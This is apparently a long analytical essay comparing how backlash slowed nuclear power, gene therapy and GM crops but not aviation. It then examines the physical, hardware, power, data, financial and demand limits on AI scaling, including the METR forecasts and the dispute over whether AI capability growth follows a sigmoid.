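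Utilities mostly gave financial reasons for cancelling nuclear reactors. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) covers the 100 reactors they had cancelled by the end of 1982. Utilities cited lower demand forecasts in about half of the cancellations, trouble raising money in 44, and changing or uncertain regulation in 37. They could give several reasons for each cancellation, and the agency warned that the stated reasons were not necessarily the real ones.

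After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, France kept ordering reactors well into the 1980s. According to Energy Transition, a website about energy policy, it was the only country in Western Europe to order a significant number in those years. An accident abroad did not have to stop a nuclear programme, though France's was unusual in having a single state-owned customer.

The Three Mile Island accident did not end the growth in American reactor orders, but it may have helped prevent a recovery. By 2010 Gallup found that 62 percent of Americans favoured nuclear power, yet utilities had started very few new projects.

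### One accident, three countries

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany, Japan and China responded very differently.

Within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors and passed a law to close the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, but a later government delayed the phase-out in 2010. Fukushima shortened the lives of working plants, but German companies had not started building a reactor since 1982.

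Japan is a better example of an accident stopping a programme that was still growing. It had 54 reactors in 2010 and planned to build at least 14 more by 2030. From September 2013 to August 2015 it ran none. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) counts 15 reactors that have restarted since the Fukushima Daiichi disaster, including one this year at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. Its owner, TEPCO, also ran Fukushima Daiichi. In November TEPCO delayed the restart of a second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*).

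China stopped approving new reactors after the accident, reviewed their safety and resumed approvals in October 2012. It approved at least ten reactors every year from 2022 to 2025, according to Sputnik's *中国新核准8台核电机组，项目总投资超1700亿元* (2026). World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026) reports the latest approvals, on 31 July.

The physical event was the same for all three countries, so it cannot explain the differences between them. Japan suffered the damage itself, Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and China had fast-growing demand for electricity and a government that opponents could not vote out.

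### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats a disease by adding or changing genetic material in a patient's cells, often using a modified virus, called a vector, to deliver it. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died four days after receiving an experimental gene therapy for a liver disorder in a University of Pennsylvania trial. His illness was mild and well controlled by diet and drugs, and *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* notes that the trial offered him little benefit. Two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*.

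The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended the university's gene therapy trials, and regulators tightened their oversight of the whole field. In France, gene therapy had successfully treated children born without a working immune system, but it then led to a leukaemia-like disease in two of them. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that in January 2003 the FDA halted all trials that used similar vectors in blood stem cells, and that it eased the halt that April.

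The formal halt lasted three months, but the recovery took much longer. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* attributes the near-standstill in development before then to the deaths and leukaemias. The United States approved Luxturna, its first viral gene therapy for an inherited disease, in 2017.

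Comparing gene therapy before and after Gelsinger's death suggests that backlash played a smaller role. Researchers had been running trials since 1990 without producing an approved treatment, so his death did not interrupt a rising trend in approvals. The French trial went ahead after his death and had a serious safety problem of its own. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, but the evidence that it worked was weak and few other countries adopted it. Unsafe vectors were probably the binding constraint, and the backlash added a delay that is hard to measure.

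Better vectors eventually removed that constraint. Researchers redesigned the viruses used in blood stem cells to make them less likely to switch on cancer genes. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania work, turned to another family of viruses, and his laboratory found the one now used in Zolgensma, a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants.

Cherqui (2026), in *Small populations, big impact*, argues that reactions to gene therapy accidents were sometimes disproportionate and delayed help for patients who had no other treatment, but that each accident taught lessons that strengthened the field. Because Cherqui co-founded a gene therapy company, the praise for these lessons is more telling than the complaint about delay. Cost is now a major obstacle. One company gave up an effective gene therapy for a rare immune disease because it could not make enough money from it.

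### Modified crops in Europe and the Americas

The European backlash against genetically modified crops followed the "mad cow disease" crisis, which had badly damaged trust in food regulators. It did not begin with an accident involving the crops. From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops.

Farmers outside the EU planted about 28 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 1998 and 81 million in 2004, mostly in North and South America. By 2019 the world total was about 190 million hectares. The EU had roughly 0.1 million of these, nearly all insect-resistant maize in Spain and Portugal. This case is the strongest evidence of the four that a backlash was the binding constraint, because the technology was advancing before the EU's freeze and places without a freeze kept using it.

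How much Europe lost is less clear. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that genetically modified crops had raised yields by an average of 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, with larger gains in developing countries. But in 2016 the US National Academies found no sign that the crops had sped up the growth of average American yields. European progress stopped as measured by planted area, but the effect on tonnes per hectare may have been small.

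Gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species, reopened the argument. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the same strict law as older modified crops. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced new rules on 17 June. Plants with a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once regulators have checked them. Those with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* adds that plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot use the easier route, and that the rules will apply from about mid-2028, two years after they enter into force.

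Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) say that the Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, points to remaining limits, including the lack of a similar route for edited farm animals and microorganisms.

### How an event stops progress

Customers usually react first. They can stop buying within days, but they can also come back quickly if the product is still on sale. American air travel fell sharply after the attacks of September 2001 and had recovered by 2004. Airship passengers could not come back because passenger service had ended.

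Direct bans last until someone changes the law, which can be long after public anger has faded. The American ban on supersonic flight over land is more than 50 years old. In 1976 California banned new sites for nuclear plants until the country had solved the problem of nuclear waste, which it still hasn't. A ban can also become irreversible in practice. A future German government could repeal the nuclear phase-out, but many of the reactors would already be partly dismantled.

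Added review slows projects without forbidding them. After the Three Mile Island accident, American regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and then required approved evacuation plans. Local officials refused to take part in such a plan for the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, which did not get its full-power licence until April 1989. It shut down two months later and never restarted. Review rules tend to outlast public anger because people blame regulators for accidents but rarely for plants that were never built.

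Lenders and insurers reassess possible losses after an accident. At Three Mile Island, insurance covered about $300 million of the roughly $1 billion clean-up. If lenders charge a utility higher interest, it may cancel a reactor even if its customers and regulators still want it. Lenders can stay cautious for as long as they remember the loss, and building several plants on budget is probably the best way to reassure them.

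The loss of recruits takes the longest to reverse. Students avoid an industry that seems to be dying, experienced workers retire, and fewer people remain to train the next generation. American universities graduated far fewer nuclear engineers in the late 1990s than two decades earlier. Inexperienced workers and suppliers later added to the cost of building the Vogtle reactors.

In Japan, some effects of the backlash have remained after public opinion changed. In 2023 an Asahi Shimbun poll found a majority in favour of restarting reactors for the first time since the Fukushima disaster. *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen auf Zurückhaltung* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the government now allows new reactors, but power companies are holding back. The restarts also bring back the problem of storing used fuel. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant* (Yamaguchi,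 2026) reports that the cooling pools at three plants will be full within five years.

### Overreaction or justified caution?

The case that the backlash was an overreaction is strongest in Germany. In 2019 Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the country's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and polluted the air. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration concluded in 1983 that finishing many cancelled reactors could have saved the country money, mainly by replacing oil and gas. That conclusion depends on the cost of finishing them, which kept rising.

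There is also good evidence that some of the caution was justified. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) points out that Fukushima's safety assessments relied on wrong assumptions about tsunamis and about whether the backup generators could all fail together. The plant's critics were right that it was less safe than its owner claimed. The warning signs in the monkeys similarly support tighter oversight of gene therapy.

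American reactors also ran better after the reforms that followed Three Mile Island. In 1979 they produced 58 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and in 2003, 88 percent. Most of the improvement came after 1987, so other changes in how utilities ran their plants must have contributed, but stricter safety rules did not prevent it.

Both readings can be right about the same accident, because a backlash usually includes several measures. Better flood protection makes a reactor safer. Closing a German reactor that faces no tsunami removes whatever risk it had, but it also ends the reactor's electricity production and doesn't make other reactors safer.

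### Why crashes didn't stop aviation

In 1929 there were 51 fatal commercial aeroplane crashes, about one for every million miles flown. Downer calculates in *Book Review* that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Flying became much safer while the number of airline passengers grew from about 31 million in 1950 to more than 4 billion in 2019.

Downer's explanation is that manufacturers build many nearly identical aircraft, change their designs slowly and investigate failures thoroughly. Several Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed in the early 1950s. Investigators traced two of the crashes to cracks that had spread from the corners of openings in the cabin, and later airliners had rounded windows. The Comet lost its lead to Boeing and Douglas, but jet travel kept growing.

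Downer argues that reactors cannot follow this path because they are too few and too varied. Aviation regulators want a critical system to fail less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 similar aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates that much experience in

1,000,000,000 / (10,000 × 3,000) ≈ 33 years

The world's 440 or so reactors, running 8,000 hours a year each, would take about 280 years to accumulate a billion hours of operation, even if they were all the same design. Downer also cites Concorde, an unusual design that had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. That is weak evidence on its own, because an airliner that averages one fatal crash per million flights would still have a 5 percent chance of crashing within its first 50,000. Reactor operators can learn from minor faults, which are much more common than meltdowns, so Downer's argument probably understates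 how much they can improve.

Aviation had other advantages over nuclear power. A crash mostly kills people who chose to fly, while a reactor accident threatens neighbours who may never have wanted the plant. Long-distance travellers had few good alternatives to flying, but utilities could burn coal instead of using uranium. Regulators could ground one aircraft model without stopping the industry. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, American regulators grounded the model for 20 months while airlines kept flying their other aircraft.

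## AI scaling: physical, hardware, power and data limits

AI developers have improved their models for more than a decade largely by training them with more computing power and data. This practice, called AI scaling, requires chips, electricity and text. A shortage of any of these could interrupt progress, as a shortage of polysilicon interrupted the fall in solar prices.

### What a scaling law predicts

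A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how poor its predictions are. Researchers train many models of different sizes and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the irreducible term, the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For their own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

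1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is roughly 6 × N × D. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. This estimate, which treated all the loss as reducible, is now mainly of historical interest. The 2022 constants imply an exponent of about −0.15 for the reducible part, if developers increase N and D in balance. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

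With either exponent, each further cut in loss by a given percentage requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the normal trend and do not show that scaling has stopped working.

### Loss and capability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and many of them have little to do with whether a model can do something useful. Small changes in accuracy can also have large effects on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes the task 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent accuracy per step it finishes 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 90 percent of the time. This is only a rough picture, because real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

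*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether capabilities grow in proportion to computing power or only by a fixed amount each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor. The scaling formula also leaves out much of what developers now do. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gains increasingly come from further training after the initial stage and from letting models use more computing while they work out an answer.

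The irreducible term, E, is a hard limit on how well a model can predict text, under stated assumptions about the kind of text and how much of it the model is given. Many different words could follow "My favourite city is", and no model can reliably predict which one a stranger wrote. Being unable to predict every word doesn't limit what AI can do. A chess program can't always predict which of several good moves its opponent will choose, but it can still win. Developers also train models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, where the aim is to succeed at the task rather than imitate a text. The estimate of E is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, refitted the 2022 data two years later and got 1.82 instead of 1.69.

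### Chips, memory and packaging

Physical inputs could stop scaling long before the formula does. They set different kinds of limits:

| Input | Recent figure | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | input shortage |
| Memory and packaging | supply short in late 2026 | input shortage; memory speed is a method limit |
| Power at one site | about 1 gigawatt | input shortage |
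| Human-written text | roughly 300 trillion tokens | method limit |
| Communication delays | serious above about 10^28 operations | method limit |
| Energy per operation | over 200,000 times the minimum | hard limit, still distant |

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of further slowing aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

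Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than new chip capacity. The two rates can't both continue for long. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new capacity doubles every year. Starting from 5 percent, the largest run would need all of a year's new chips in a little over four years.

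Chip supply has several bottlenecks. AI processors use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in large quantities, and a specialised packaging process joins the memory to the processor. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) listed both among the shortages holding back data centres. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

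These are input shortages, because more factories would relieve them. Some suppliers are already expanding quickly. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and more powerful designs accounted for the rest of the increase.

Memory speed is a separate problem. To produce a token, a model has to read its parameters from memory. Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters can produce at most

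3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

for a single user on one chip, however fast the chip does arithmetic. This is a method limit. Serving many users at once spreads each read over many tokens, and faster memory raises the limit directly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown almost twice as much as raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

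### Electric power

One of the largest AI data centres, built by Amazon for Anthropic in Indiana, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. The top of that range is more than the roughly 10 gigawatts that all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

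The total amount of electricity is a smaller problem than delivering it to one place. A run that draws 16 gigawatts for 100 days uses

16 × 24 × 100 = 38,400 gigawatt-hours

or about 38 terawatt-hours. The IEA expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, twice as much as in 2025, so even this run would take less than 4 percent. But the agency also reports long delays in grid connections, and planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

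Power is therefore another input in short supply. Developers can install their own gas turbines or split a training run across several sites, but turbines and transformers are also scarce. New transmission lines often take a decade, so the power shortage could last much longer than the polysilicon shortage.

Construction plans are weak evidence that growth in computing capacity at the largest AI sites will slow. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would pass the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips by January 2028, but the largest site planned for that date on the group's mid-2026 list would have 3.7 million. Companies may still announce or enlarge other projects.

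### Running out of text

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of three either way. By the 2022 scaling law, a well-balanced model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Combined with the 6 × N × D rule, this gives

D = √(20 × compute / 6)

The largest training run that Epoch AI had recorded by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A balanced run of that size needs about 41 trillion tokens. Using all 300 trillion tokens would take 54 times as much compute, which is two and a half years away if training compute grows fivefold a year. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that models learn almost as much from text repeated up to four times as from new text. Repeating all the text four times would allow another 16-fold increase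 in compute, adding less than two years at the same growth rate.

The stock of human writing grows slowly, even if developers pay more for it. But this limits only training on text that people have written. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the limit fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own attempts at tasks. For example, a model can try a programming problem thousands of times and learn from the solutions that pass the tests. This works best where a computer can check the answer. It is less clear how well it works for tasks such as managing a company, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

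### Communication and heat

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text by passing results through the model's layers in order, then back in reverse. They combine their updates to the model before the next step begins. Adding chips can't shorten a step below the time this sequence takes.

A 90-day training run that processes 300 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million needs 5 million steps, which leaves about 1.6 seconds for each. If the model has 100 layers, and each step goes through them once forward and once backward, each pass through a layer has to take less than 8 milliseconds. Signals between chips in the same building take far less time than that. A round trip through optical fibre between sites 1,000 kilometres apart takes 10 milliseconds, so distant sites can combine results once per step but not after every layer.

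Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that, in a three-month training run, delays in moving data begin to waste a large share of the chips' time above about 10^28 operations, and that runs above 10^31 operations are infeasible. The lower figure is 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The speed of light is a hard limit, but both estimates are limits of the training method because they depend on batch size and model shape. Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, and training on a model's own attempts needs less communication because the attempts can run independently.

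Thermodynamics sets a much more distant limit. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least kT ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules. An H100 uses 700 watts for about 10^15 operations a second, or 7 × 10^(−13) joules per operation. If each operation erases around 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that chips made from today's kind of transistor could become only about 200 times as efficient.

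### What a slowdown in computing would do

The most likely physical problem is therefore that shortages of chips and power will slow the growth of computing, rather than stop it suddenly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much that would delay progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

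In their model, the time horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, M. Efficiency improves through experiments, which need computing of their own, X:

H = F(M × C)

growth rate of M ∝ X^λ / M^β

A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. M can then keep growing at a steady rate only if X keeps growing too. Since the time horizon and computing both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that

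growth rate of H = constant × growth rate of computing

If the growth rate of computing halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

The three researchers tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. The relation between time horizon and training compute was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for how well each model balanced size and data removed much of that levelling. The researchers do not regard this as decisive.

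The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which the company's computing grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the models had to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. For example, if the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months after three more doublings, a milestone four doublings away arrives 7 months late and one ten doublings away arrives 49 months late.

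The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that computing power, rather than research labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. If AI systems can do much of the research and get more out of each experiment, progress could speed up even while growth in computing power slows.

### The sigmoid dispute

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's data to argue, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, that progress might already be slowing. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, was 6 June 2025. The best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of three or four hours.

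The sigmoid fitted the 15 points much more closely than METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the sigmoid. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10 percent error counted equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the time horizon itself, so the few most recent models dominated the result. They acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable. They also judged the sigmoid on the same data they used to fit it.

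Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with a better-explained mechanism. It multiplies two S-curves, one for AI's basic ability and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training AI models to do in 2024. In this model, basic ability passed its turning point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, progress would then flatten. They presented this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a firm forecast. *Position*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also calls for better ways to evaluate such forecasts.

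Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that every exponential trend must end, but that forecasters often announce the end too early. He cites repeated predictions that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and notes that the next AI model released after the sigmoid paper landed well above its curve. For someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, Alexander suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. For a trend seven years old, the chance that it ends within two more years is then

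1 − 7/(7 + 2) ≈ 22 percent

This rule is a reasonable starting point, but people know something about what causes AI progress, and the supply of chips and power is a better basis for a forecast than the age of the trend. Alexander's examples are also selected failures, so they have the same weakness as the well-known wrong forecasts about chips.

Later data settled part of the dispute. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports a longest time horizon of 12 hours, about three times the ceiling implied by the simple sigmoid. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a fairer test, judging each curve by how well it predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

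The two-part model is harder to reject with time horizons, because its forecast matched METR's trend until July 2026. By then the best models' time horizons were close to the longest that METR could measure. If a test has too few long tasks, its results can plateau or become very uncertain even while models keep improving. The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gives little support to a flattening that summer, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

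There is also good reason to expect some slowing. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, uses a sizeable share of computing. Raising that share from 1 percent to 50 percent gives developers 50 times as much computing for reinforcement learning without buying any chips, but they can do this only once.

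### Faster improvement at Anthropic

The strongest recent evidence against a flattening in AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

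Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated the performance of Anthropic's earlier models.

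METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance with research accounted for about 80 percent of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If METR is right, capabilities at Anthropic did not grow in proportion to its computing, contrary to the model of Whitfill and colleagues. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strongest claims that computing limits AI research, but that computing could still become a bottleneck later.

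Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Benchmarks of well-specified tasks are also a poor measure of how fast models are improving at messier work. One year of faster progress at one company doesn't show that the pace will last.

The cause of the acceleration is more doubtful than the acceleration itself. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that METR's published chart also fits a single jump, when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

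These explanations lead to different forecasts. If reasoning training caused the acceleration, Anthropic's models should keep improving at roughly the new rate, or more slowly once that training uses much of the company's computing power. If AI assistance caused most of it, the rate should keep rising as the assistants improve, at least until a shortage of chips limits experiments.

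## AI scaling: money, demand, redirected effort and regulation

Even if suppliers could provide all the chips and power that AI developers want, developers would still need money to pay for them, customers who value better models, and governments and neighbours who let them build.

### The price of the next training run

The cost of training the leading models grows about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The group also estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year, which together would imply nearly the same growth in cost, about 3.4-fold a year (5/1.49).

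Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, but a rough estimate is possible for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Training it took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40 percent of that in training. If an hour on one chip costs $2, the run cost

(5 × 10^26) / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $700 million

This leaves out salaries and experiments. The table shows when the cost of a run, $700 million in mid-2025, would reach three larger sums. *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*, a post on the investor blog SaaStr, gives the first two, which are company projections and may already be out of date. The third is the forecast for 2027 in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The slowest growth rate is roughly the average since 2016, and the fastest is how quickly costs would grow if chips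 stopped getting cheaper.

| Sum | Cost grows 2.4-fold a year | 3.5-fold | 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion (Anthropic's peak yearly training cost) | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| $121 billion (OpenAI's computing budget for 2028) | 2031 | 2029 | 2028 |
| $1.1 trillion (yearly capital spending of the largest cloud companies) | 2033 | 2031 | 2030 |

A developer would run out of money before these dates, because it also needs computing for experiments and customers. If one run can use at most a fifth of the sum, the dates in the middle column come about 15 months earlier. 3.5-fold annual growth therefore probably can't last much beyond 2030, unless budgets far exceed current plans.

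Capital spending has kept growing so far. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion spent by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Vanguard's chart shows a consensus forecast that spending by the largest cloud companies will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay nearly flat until 2030. That would be a plateau, but such forecasts have been much too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts' consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives a 2027 forecast of over $1.5 trillion for a slightly larger group of companies.

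The cloud companies can no longer pay for this growth from their own income. Epoch AI found that capital spending at five of them was growing about 70 percent a year, while the cash from their operations grew 23 percent. On those trends the two would be equal around the third quarter of 2026. A year later, the companies would have to find

1 − 1.23/1.70 ≈ 28 percent

of their capital spending elsewhere, from savings, loans or new shares, and after two years 48 percent.

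Lenders have been willing to finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without the guarantee, at 8.5 percent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing. This is reasonable for now, but the guarantors profit from the same boom, so a fall in demand for AI would weaken both borrowers and guarantors.

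### Revenue against spending

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is more than twice the price of CERN's next collider, which governments have yet to approve. Several companies are building on this scale at once. Like chipmakers, they can build in stages and pay for each stage by selling what the last one produces. The chips that train a model can later serve customers.

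Revenue has roughly kept pace with training costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. It also points out that if revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years, so this growth has to slow unless AI transforms the whole economy.

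The latest results are mixed. The table's figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*; The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*; and Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. The figures for OpenAI's commitments come from a Korean report, 박 (2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

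| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Spending commitments | $895 billion, mostly for computing | about $750 billion for computing |

The revenue figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its share. Anthropic's growth of 47 percent in the quarter was much slower than the previous quarter's 144 percent, but it would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year. OpenAI's position is weaker. According to 박, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged in two months and about 20 percent below the company's target. OpenAI's commitments run to the end of the decade and, spread over four years, come to about $190 billion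 a year, nearly four times its current revenue.

Money is therefore not the binding constraint on AI scaling today. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. There is a good case that money will become the constraint around the end of the decade if revenue growth falls well below threefold a year. If buyers cancelled orders for chips that suppliers could deliver, or lenders refused to lend without a guarantee, that would show money had become the constraint. OpenAI has already reduced a funding round and lowered the valuation it was seeking, which is a mild warning about one company.

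### Do users need better models?

Demand for better models would saturate if cheap ones did everything buyers wanted. Cheap models are improving quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

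The realism of AI-generated images may already have reached saturation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults correctly identified images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71 percent of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54 percent, close to guessing. As with 8K televisions, most viewers can't see much further improvement. Models still have room to improve at office work. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two most capable on its index, real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

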